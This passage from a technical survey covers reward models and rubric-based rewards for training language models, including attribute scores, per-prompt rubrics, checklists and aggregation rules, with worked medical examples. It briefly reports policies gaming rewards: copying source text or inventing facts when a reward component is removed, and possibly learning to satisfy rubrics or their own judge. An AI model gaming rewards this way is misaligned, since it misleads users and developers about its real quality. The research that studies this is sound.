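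- Relevance: +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, depending on whether it is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent.
- Factuality: +1 or −1 for each sentence, depending on whether the supplied source passages support it.
- Completeness: one score for the whole response, learned from comparisons.

A program multiplied these scores by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 respectively and gave the training algorithm each reward at the end of its segment. The paper illustrates this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. A response first claims falsely that it takes longer, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, totaling −0.2. The second gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Training can therefore discourage the false sentence and encourage the true one, which a single reward for the whole answer can't do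 directly.

Marking errors took annotators about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole answers, and the narrower judgments were easier for a model to learn. The completeness model predicted 70.9% of comparisons correctly, compared with 57.2% for a model of overall preference. The effect on the final answers was smaller. Human evaluators preferred answers from the policy trained with the three reward models in 30.5% of cases and answers from a policy trained on overall preferences in 24.5%, with the rest tied. Both policies used T5-large, which is very small by current standards.

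The three rewards also conflicted, so each reward model limited how much the policy could gain by optimizing for the other two. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages, the average answer length grew from 102 to 179, and the completeness score rose sharply. When they removed the factuality model, the policy gave short, direct answers with many invented facts.

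### How far the attributes overlap

Separate scores are most useful when they carry separate information. In HelpSteer, the four other attributes correlated with helpfulness as follows.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 |
| Coherence | 0.63 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 |
| Complexity | 0.24 |

Wang, Dong and colleagues reported that the four attributes together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness ratings, which they took as a sign that the list covers most of what makes a response helpful. Correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its correlation with helpfulness (0.8525 before rounding). Coherence, complexity and verbosity still describe the response, but together they explain only about 0.3 percentage points more of the variance in helpfulness.

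Correctness may have mattered most to the raters, especially since many of the prompts asked for summaries or for information from a supplied text. Raters may also have formed an overall impression first and let it influence both ratings. The correlations fit both explanations, and they could be very different for stories or emotional support.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues examined what reward models learn about such attributes without being given a list. Their benchmark, MRMBench, published in November 2025, covers harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes. For each attribute, they kept the reward model fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict the human label from the model's internal representation of a response. The benchmark's easy version has two labels, such as correct and incorrect, and the hard version adds a middle one.

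Of the models in their main results, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest averages, 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one. A baseline built on the same language model scored 75.2% and 62.0%. No reward model did well on all six attributes. On the easy version, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 90.9% for harmlessness but 69.9% for coherence, while the small RM-Gemma-2B scored 74.5% for correctness and 54.5% for harmlessness, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Huo and colleagues suggest that the training data may emphasise some attributes over others, or that current training methods may balance them badly.

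Some of these accuracies probably look better than they are. Five models scored exactly 90.9% for complexity on the easy version, which suggests that their classifiers may have always predicted the more common label. Even a successful classifier shows only that the representation contains information about an attribute, not that the layer producing the reward uses it.

To test whether the benchmark results matter for training, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons each and used PPO to train a policy against each. For every attribute, the correlation between the reward model's benchmark accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. But the reward models differed mainly in how much data they were trained on, and more data could have improved both accuracy and win rate without one causing the other.

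### Learning to combine separate judges

A developer can also have a separate language model judge score each attribute, then learn from data how to combine the scores. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) did this with ten judges, covering qualities such as truthfulness, clarity, conciseness and harmlessness. In place of human raters, they prompted a language model to play 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. For each of 2,000 responses from UltraFeedback, a randomly chosen character gave a rating, and they trained the system to predict that rating from the judges' scores.

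They measured success with R², the share of variance in the ratings that a method explains.

| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Average of the ten judges | 0.498 |
| Learned linear rescaling | 0.544 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

A generalized additive model fits a curve for each judge and adds the results, so a rise in truthfulness from 2 to 4 can count for more than a rise from 8 to 10. The neural network also lets one judge's score change the effect of another's, but this brought almost no improvement. Rescaling alone produced more than half of the gain over the plain average, so weighting the judges differently added only a modest benefit.

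Disagreement among the characters affected the fit more than the choice of formula did. When Sprejer and colleagues replaced one random character's rating with the average of all 14, R² for the additive model rose to 0.695. A model trained for the student character alone reached 0.693, but one for the child reached only 0.442. Some of the apparent error in a combined score may therefore reflect real differences in what readers want, although simulated characters are a weak substitute for people.

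The additive model relied most consistently on truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency. Honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth contributed least. The ranking was based on statistical significance, so an attribute could rank low because another judge already supplied the same information, as truthfulness might for honesty. Harmlessness may have ranked low because few of the responses were harmful. A developer who dropped that judge to save money would not notice the problem until the model received a dangerous prompt. Sprejer and colleagues also suggest using such rankings to check that critical attributes have not been overlooked.

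### When the relevant attributes change

ArmoRM's gate and the learned combinations both keep the list of attributes fixed. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), at Alibaba, argue that a fixed list is a mistake for many open-ended tasks. They write the ideal score of a response as a weighted sum, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where each z is a quality and each w is its importance. In their view, nobody can know which qualities belong in the sum, or how much each should count, before seeing the prompt and the two responses.

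In one example from Wang, Wang and colleagues, a user asks for a comforting message to a friend who has lost his job. One response is cheerful and says that everything happens for a reason, and the human critic objects that it dismisses the friend's pain. Neither UltraFeedback nor HelpSteer has an attribute for that fault. A rater could lower the helpfulness score, but the score would not show what was wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues accept that a predefined list suits tasks with clear rules, such as writing database queries or checking citations, but they think it fails for open conversation, role-play and long plans.

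The claim about the prompt seems convincing, and it is also the reason for writing a separate rubric for each prompt. The claim about the pair is less clear. Under a weighted sum, A beats B if the total of w × (A's score − B's score) across attributes is positive. When two replies to the parent are equally accurate, the accuracy term is zero, so warmth can decide the result without any change in the weights. Weights need to depend on the pair only in more complicated cases, such as when warmth should count only if both replies are medically safe. Such weights would be awkward for GRPO, since a response could have a different score against each other response in its group. The argument is theoretical, and the paper's experiments don't directly compare fixed attributes with flexible ones.

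As an alternative, Wang, Wang and colleagues develop a generative reward model, a judge that writes a critique of two responses before naming the better one. It can choose new criteria for every pair, but it can also choose poor ones. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure how closely models' critiques matched those of human annotators. When the judge had named the right winner, its critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself and 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models date from the first half of 2025, and their successors may do better.

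### Comparability, inspection and control

UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, ArmoRM and Fine-Grained RLHF date from 2023 and 2024. Newer reward models for open-ended text often write critiques or score responses against prompt-specific rubrics. Researchers still use the older attributes as training labels, baselines and measurement tools because a fixed list has practical advantages.

A fixed list of attributes allows comparisons across prompts, since the same written scale for correctness applies to a tax question and a medical one. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used ArmoRM and similar models to rank more than 4,000 language models on helpfulness and honesty. Asking people to compare that many models would have been impractical. Rubrics written for individual prompts don't share criteria, which makes it harder to see that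 a policy is becoming more helpful but less honest over thousands of prompts.

A fixed list also makes some faults easier to find. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward that comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length, which a developer could notice and correct. Attributes can help with a reward model that has only one output, too. Huo and colleagues grouped such a model's internal representations by attribute label and measured how far each new response was from the nearest group. They discarded responses that were too far away, reasoning that their rewards depended on something unknown. The policy's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

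*reward-lens* (2026) compared the internals of ArmoRM with those of a single-score Skywork model. In the Skywork model, half of the final score difference between two responses didn't appear until about 90% of the way through the layers, whichever quality the pair tested. In ArmoRM, it appeared earlier on average, and the point at which it appeared varied much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes this to ArmoRM's separate attributes and gate, but other differences between the two models could also explain it.

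Separate scores also let a developer change what a policy learns without collecting new labels. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became almost 50% longer. The share of sentences that their factuality model accepted rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of sentence parts accepted as relevant fell from 64% to 43%. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) mixed pairs of ArmoRM's 19 outputs to create different training preferences, and *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) used the five HelpSteer2 attributes to define different targets for a model to match. Some training methods let a user adjust the weights after training. This control depends on the scores measuring what their names suggest, and correlations between attributes can't establish that they do.

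## Rubrics written for each prompt

A rubric written for one prompt can include requirements that no general attribute covers, such as a particular dose of a particular drug. Its weighted criteria can be positive, describing merits, or negative, describing faults.

### A complete rubric and its reward

One rubric from the training data of Gunjal and colleagues accompanies a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old man in the first four hours of treatment for dangerously acidic blood. He weighs 65 kg and has a base deficit of 40, a measure of how much alkali his blood lacks. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

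Suppose a response calculates 780 mEq correctly and notes that the acidosis is severe and needs careful treatment. It then recommends the full dose without mentioning the risk. A judge could mark it like this:

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Does it apply? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × body weight × 0.3 | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 | No | 0 |
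| Explains why the first dose should correct only part of the deficit | 4 | No | 0 |
| Shows that 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, then adjusts the dose for safety | 3 | No | 0 |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis needing caution | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Fault: gives the full dose without mentioning the risks of rapid correction | −1 | Yes | 0 |

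The standard reward gives credit for merits present and faults avoided:

reward = (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight, ignoring minus signs

The response earns 10 of 23 points, a reward of 0.43. A response that recommended 150 mEq and explained why, but omitted the calculation and the patient's details, would also earn 10 points (5 + 4 + 1), so these weights give a dangerous answer and a safe one the same reward.

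When Gunjal and colleagues used this formula in training, they replaced the numerical weights with fixed values of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for faults, which they call pitfalls. The dangerous answer then gets 2.0/5.3 = 0.38 and the safe one 2.6/5.3 = 0.49. Most of the change comes from the fault, which now counts almost as much as an essential criterion.

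Adding up the points for satisfied criteria is a common approach, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, note. Some scoring systems, including HealthBench's, subtract points for faults and divide by the total positive weight. Write P and N for the total positive and negative weights, p for the positive weight met, and n for the weight of the faults present. The two scores are then related by a straight line:

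(p + N − n) / (P + N) = [P × (p − n)/P + N] / (P + N)

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so both versions give the same advantages. The choice matters when a developer compares scores between prompts or discards responses below a fixed threshold.

### Criteria written by physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations of one or more turns. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and weighted them by clinical importance, and a GPT-4-series model judges the responses. The overall score averages the percentage earned in each conversation, so a conversation with 30 criteria counts no more than one with five. Faults in a response can push the score for that conversation below zero, but the final average is kept between 0 and 100. HealthBench also reports scores on five broad qualities, including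 accuracy, completeness and communication.

Even a yes-or-no criterion needs grading rules. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, told their judge that a response must meet every part of a criterion, but anything after "such as" is only an example. A response that warns of stomach cramps from iron tablets can therefore satisfy a criterion about side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation."

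Experts' criteria seem worth having where developers can afford them. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that human-written, question-specific rubrics were better than coarser ones at ranking a human-written response above one a model had written to fit randomly chosen criteria. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, rubrics revised by people were generally stricter than those from three language models. The paper suggests that people mainly corrected criteria that were too lenient or vague.

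*Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with about seven expert criteria each and found a modest gain from training on those criteria. The average rubric score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its responses became a third shorter. The measured gain is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers measured it on the same 81 prompts they used to choose the best version of the model.

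### Rubrics written from a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues avoided the cost of experts by having language models write rubrics from reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for the medical prompts, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, wrote them for about 20,000 science prompts. The researchers told the models to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, and the rubrics averaged 7.5.

A reference answer doesn't always provide much guidance. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers) affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence saying that ethanol dissolves it better. The model therefore had to supply most of the seven criteria, and one of them gives 4 of the 25 points for explaining what immulcifiers do. A response that questioned the word could lose those points.

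In the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, Gunjal and colleagues reported relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, over a policy trained on a judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10. In the best-performing variant, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating, instead of using the formula above. Rubrics written for each prompt did better than a fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being correct and concise.

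A second experiment shows more clearly where the gains came from. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. In all three rubric versions in the table, a judge reads the rubric and then gives a single rating.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's direct rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
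| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2, so almost two-thirds of the total gain came without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric "significantly surpasses" rating against a reference, but the difference is only 0.3 points. The rubric written without a reference beat the direct rating by 8.1 points, which is better evidence that written criteria help.

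The physicians' rubrics did about as well as the best model-written ones, so this kind of training may not need expensive criteria. But the test uses a language model to judge how well policies satisfy physicians' criteria, and a one-point difference is weak evidence of which rubrics are medically better.

The details of the rubrics mattered less than one might expect. In a further test, the full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%. Removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect this is because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

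### Checklists of possible failures

Another way to find criteria is to look at how responses go wrong. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer real users' requests. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model then listed the ways a response could fail as yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100. This produced checklists for 130,000 requests.

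The judge, again the 72-billion-parameter model, scored from 0 to 100 how well a response met each item. The researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. When code could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged the judge's score with a program's result of 0 or 100. Early policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added to every checklist an item requiring a direct and relevant answer.

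They used these scores to compare two responses to each request, both written by the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The one with the higher weighted average became the chosen response, and the other became the rejected one. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, then trained the policy on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reinforcement learning loop. Score gaps affected which pairs they kept but didn't enter the training loss.

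The researchers kept the policy and set of requests the same and tested other ways of choosing the winner. The first three benchmarks below test how well a model follows detailed constraints, and the last two test general assistance.

| How the winner was chosen | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
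| Skywork, a single learned score | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 19 attributes | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The checklist was the only method that improved the policy on all five benchmarks. The paper's title still overstates the result, because Skywork did better on both tests of general assistance, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Averaging the judge's ratings on UltraFeedback's four fixed attributes also beat the checklist on AlpacaEval (38.7), but did worse on the other four benchmarks.

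The checklist seems to help most with requests that have many specific requirements. On FollowBench, the share of responses meeting every constraint rose most clearly for constraints on content, from 60.0% to 66.4%. A content constraint might require the model to consider recent inflation when answering a question about interest rates.

The results also depended on how the checklists were written. Checklists that the model wrote from the request alone raised FollowBench only to 72.8 and slightly lowered IFEval, to 76.9. When Viswanathan and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, teaching it to imitate existing responses worked better on FollowBench than training it with checklists (55.8 against 51.7).

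### Why a rubric might beat a single rating

The two rows that use the same judge give the fairest comparison in the table. Both average 25 scores, and adding a checklist improved every result by 3.4 to 8.0 points.

Two examples from Viswanathan and colleagues suggest why. The judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" and a garbled mixture of languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95.2 and 0. The Skywork model gave very different scores, 33.1 and 8.0, to two good sentences containing the word "dense". The checklist judge gave them 97.3 and 96.6. The researchers chose these examples, so they don't show how common either problem is.

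Narrow questions may also be easier for weak judges. When Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with four judges, the policies scored 25.0% to 27.9% with rubrics and 22.0% to 25.4% without them. The gain was largest, at 4.7 points, for the policy trained with the smallest judge, which had seven billion parameters. In a separate test, judges of every size were better at telling a clinician-approved answer from a deliberately worsened copy when they had a rubric. Many of the edits removed facts or warnings, and such faults are the easiest to catch with criteria.

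A rubric can also supply knowledge that the judge lacks. A small judge model may not be able to produce the safe first dose of bicarbonate, but it can check whether a response gives 150 mEq. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* derives rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and also gives the judge supporting material withheld from the policy. The trained policy, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, received 71.7% of the available reward on new rubrics and improved on four reasoning benchmarks.

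### Separating excellent responses from good ones

A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better response in each of 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric. With rubrics it had written from the prompt alone, its accuracy fell to 42.9%, worse than guessing. When it was given sample responses before writing the rubrics, its accuracy rose to 66.8%. Criteria written without examples may be too general to separate two plausible answers.

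*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the difference between excellent and merely great responses matters most. Training moves the policy towards responses with high rewards, so the reward model's mistakes about those responses do the most damage. Suppose a reward model ranks 16 replies to the parent whose baby has a fever and picks the best one. Swapping the top two replies would change its pick, but swapping the bottom two would not.

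Excellent responses are rare in a weak policy's own output, so *Chasing the Tail* takes examples from other sources and has a language model write rubrics from them. A score learned from those examples might pick up irrelevant habits of whoever wrote them, such as their typical length. According to the paper, rubrics should avoid this problem because their criteria leave out such features.

Shen and colleagues, at Meta, automate the search for finer criteria in a method called recursive rubric decomposition:

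- A language model writes an initial rubric after seeing the prompt and eight sample responses.
- If more than two of the samples satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
- A filter removes criteria that favour a response from the weak Llama3-8B over one from GPT-4o, and another removes near-duplicates.
- The process stops once the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

The average JudgeBench rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. With weights that also accounted for overlap between criteria, GPT-4o's accuracy reached 73.3%, compared with 67.6% for the *Chasing the Tail* method. That result used samples from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and accuracy fell to 60.3% when the much weaker Llama3.1-8B replaced Gemini. This drop supports the case for comparing strong responses with one another, although JudgeBench mostly tests factual and technical correctness.

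The filter against misaligned criteria can remove good ones, because a weaker model sometimes writes the better response. For example, it could drop a criterion that correctly rewarded brevity because GPT-4o's answer was too long.

Shen and colleagues also used their rubrics to train two small policies on 4,000 user requests. Qwen3-4B's reward rose by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubric methods. These percentages are hard to compare if each policy's reward came from its own rubrics, because stricter rubrics give lower starting scores and leave more room to improve. Outside tests are more informative. On the difficult part of HealthBench, Qwen3-4B gained 16.0 points for instruction following and 12.5 for completeness, but only 5.5 for accuracy.

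### Rubrics on a larger scale

Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, combined several of these ideas to produce about 110,000 rubrics for medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview each wrote criteria from a reference response and a list of principles for good rubrics. A model merged these criteria, then compared two high-scoring responses and added stricter criteria that distinguished between them. For example, "Is the code correct?" might lead to a criterion about whether the code handles a particular edge case efficiently. Medical and writing rubrics averaged more than 30 criteria.

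They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, GPT-5.1 wrote six responses to each prompt, and the model learned to imitate the highest-scoring one if its rubric score was above 0.6. The second stage used reinforcement learning through DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with the weighted rubric score as the reward. Programs checked criteria such as a ban on commas, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged the rest. The table gives the results for the larger model.

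| Version of Qwen3-14B | HealthBench | IFEval | Creative writing | Arena-Hard V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.8 | 49.5 | 36.0 | 5.2 |
| Official chat model, without its reasoning mode | 46.7 | 85.6 | 64.6 | 21.0 |
| Imitation only | 44.4 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 34.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 66.2 | 85.0 | 62.9 | 65.6 |
| Both stages | 69.3 | 92.6 | 70.4 | 74.4 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that their model's score of 69.3 on HealthBench beats the 67.2 reported for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. They ran reinforcement learning separately for each domain, so the score appears to come from a version specialised in medicine and doesn't show that their model is a better general assistant. They also say that reinforcement learning alone always beat imitation alone, but their 14-billion-parameter model scored lower on creative writing with reinforcement learning (62.9) than with imitation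 (66.9).

The quality of the rubrics made a large difference. Li and colleagues wrote new rubrics for the medical questions used by Gunjal and colleagues and trained Qwen3-14B on each version. The HealthBench score was 47.7 with the old rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. Much of the gain probably came from using newer language models to write the rubrics, because in another experiment on RubricHub's medical data, simple rubrics from GPT-5.1 alone gave a score of 60.9. The full procedure raised that to 66.2.

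Li and colleagues' final rubrics contain no negative criteria, which list faults separately. Adding such criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on them. Gunjal and colleagues had found that including negative criteria made no difference.

Stricter criteria can also be strange. One sample rubric is for a patient who had ankle surgery and asks why their foot turns red when it touches the floor. It gives 10 points for using the exact phrase "dependent rubor" and defining it, the same as for listing the warning signs that need urgent care. Five criteria about exact wording or formatting account for 42 of the 228 points. These criteria distinguish between responses, but a patient might not care about most of them.

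Long rubrics also take a lot of compute. With eight responses per prompt and 30 criteria, the judge has to give 240 verdicts per prompt. A smaller judge would use less compute, but when Li and colleagues used one with seven billion parameters, the policy's HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 60.3.

An earlier project, Rubicon, built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, language models or both. Its developers reported better results on open-ended tasks. On instruction-following benchmarks, its score fell slightly on IFEval, from 83.55 to 81.70, but rose on Collie and IFScale. In tests by Li and colleagues, Rubicon's 30-billion-parameter model scored 82.9 on IFEval, while their own 14-billion-parameter model scored 92.6. Li and colleagues used programs to check exact constraints, which may explain part of the difference.

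### The judges used for training and testing

Evaluating a policy with the same judge used to train it, rather than a separate reference judge, may overstate its improvement. The main studies differ in how well they guard against this.

| Study | Judge in training | Tests of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini | HealthBench, judged by gpt-4o-mini; multiple-choice science questions |
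| Viswanathan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and programs | Five public benchmarks, including IFEval, which programs check |
| Li and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B and programs | Public benchmarks, including HealthBench, IFEval and multiple-choice science questions |
| Shen and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B | HealthBench and BiGGen Bench, both scored with prompt-specific criteria |

Only Gunjal and colleagues clearly used the same model as the judge in training and in their main open-ended test. But Li and colleagues and Shen and colleagues also relied heavily on tests in which a language model checks a response against written criteria. A policy that learns to mention every point a rubric might contain could do well on such tests, whichever model is the judge.

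Gains are smaller on tests that don't use a language model judge. Gunjal and colleagues report a relative improvement of 7% on multiple-choice science questions and 31% on HealthBench. Viswanathan and colleagues' policy improved by 1.3 points on IFEval. Li and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model beat the official chat version by 7.0 points on IFEval and 7.4 on the science questions, but by 22.6 on HealthBench. Rubric training may help most with open-ended answers, which multiple-choice questions and format checks can't measure. The larger gains could also come partly from learning to satisfy rubrics, and these scores aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

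## Combining criterion scores into one reward

GRPO needs a single reward for each response, but a judge may score a response on several criteria. An aggregation rule is the formula that combines these scores into one reward. Given the same responses and scores, training can encourage a response under one rule and discourage it under another.

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Taking both raises the risk of serious bleeding. A made-up rubric has three criteria, and the policy has written three responses.

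| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of bleeding | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Offers a safer alternative | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is clear and brief | 2 | No | Yes | No |

### Weighted sums and cancellation

The usual rule is the weighted sum, as in the bicarbonate example. With w for the weight of a criterion and s for its mark, 1 or 0:

reward = sum of (w × s) / sum of w

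This gives A and B 0.5 each and C 0.8. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.141, so the GRPO advantages are −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41. Training makes C more probable and discourages A and B equally.

But A is better than B. B recommends a different painkiller without saying why, so a man who already has ibuprofen at home might take it anyway. B's points for two lesser criteria offset the points it lost for the missing warning, an effect called cancellation.

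### Required criteria and minimum scores

A developer can prevent this particular trade by making the warning a requirement:

reward = weighted sum if the response meets every required criterion, otherwise 0

The rewards become 0.5, 0 and 0.8, and the advantages become 0.20, −1.31 and 1.11. A's reward hasn't changed, but B's zero lowers the group mean to 0.43. A's advantage therefore changes from negative to positive, and training now makes A slightly more probable.

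In this group, doubling the weight of the warning to 10 would have the same effect as making it a requirement. The scores would be 10, 5 and 13 out of 15, and the differences between them are in the same proportions as those between 5, 0 and 8. The two rules can behave differently in other groups. If no response contains the warning, a requirement gives them all zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, whereas a weight of 10 still separates a response that offers an alternative from one that doesn't. Enough minor criteria can also outweigh a weight of 10, which is impossible with a requirement.

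A stricter rule uses only the lowest mark:

reward = lowest score on any criterion

With yes-or-no marks, all three responses get zero, so this rule needs finer scores. Suppose the judge scores each of the three criteria out of 10. A gets 9, 1 and 3; B gets 1, 9 and 9; and C gets 9, 8 and 4. The reward is the lowest score, which is 1 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C. A and B tie again because the rule ignores the weights and penalizes a missing alternative as much as a missing warning.

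Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared these rules in *Focal Reward* by training three Qwen models on 10,000 general and 10,000 science prompts with rubrics and averaging the results over six benchmarks. In their version of the requirement rule, called a veto, hard rules decide whether a response can earn its reward.

| Aggregation rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
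| No further training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |

Both weighted sums, one with equal weights and one with criterion weights from GPT-4o, beat the veto and the minimum for every model on every benchmark. On AlpacaEval, a test of general assistance, the veto and the minimum left the largest model worse than before training. The choice between the two sets of weights mattered much less.

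These results are a good reason not to use a veto or a minimum as the default. They are weaker evidence on whether to require a bleeding warning, because the benchmarks measure average quality, and HealthBench, the only medical one, itself uses a weighted sum. A rule that reduced the number of rare but dangerous answers could easily score lower on these benchmarks.

### One score from a judge that reads the rubric

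A developer can also let the judge weigh the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, which they call implicit aggregation. They call a weighted sum of separate criterion scores explicit aggregation.

A sensible judge might give the three warfarin responses 6, 2 and 8. The advantages would be 0.27, −1.34 and 1.07, much as if the warning had been a requirement. But a judge that gave more weight to B's clarity might give 4, 7 and 8, and training would then encourage B even though it has no warning. The developer would see only the ratings and couldn't tell from them how much weight the judge gave each criterion.

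In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, implicit aggregation gave the strongest overall results across medicine and science. Models trained with either implicit aggregation or fixed weights beat the original Qwen2.5-7B and its official instruction-tuned version. The researchers describe fixed weights as easier to interpret and control but hard to tune and sometimes brittle, and they leave the choice to the developer.

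The comparison tested only one set of explicit weights, which the researchers had picked by hand, so better weights might have closed the gap. It is also unclear how much the implicit judge used the stated importance of each criterion, since removing the labels "essential", "important" and "optional" did not lower the policy's score in a separate test. The judge may have relied on its own knowledge of what matters in a medical answer, and a judge with less knowledge of the subject might do this badly.

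### Adding an overall score and program checks

The two kinds of score can also go into the same reward. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combined three signals, each between 0 and 1:

- Rubric score: a weighted average of marks for each criterion, with 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no.
- Overall score: a judge's rating of the whole response, given without the rubric.
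- Code score: the share of hard constraints, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, that a program finds the response has met.

Before training, one language model writes the rubric from the prompt, and another extracts the hard constraints and writes the programs. Every response to that prompt then faces the same criteria and checks. With α as the weight of the overall score, the reward is

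reward = (rubric score + code score + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

If a prompt has no hard constraints, the code score drops out and the denominator becomes 1 + α. Weng and colleagues set α to 1 when ranking responses and reduced it steadily during training, because they expected specific requirements to matter more as responses improved.

The parts of the reward were tested separately. The language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both ranked responses on RewardBench 2 and supplied the rewards for training a seven-billion-parameter policy. The last two columns show the trained policy's scores on following exact instructions (IFEval) and on writing (WritingBench).

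| Source of the reward | RewardBench 2 | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork, a single learned score | 84.1 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
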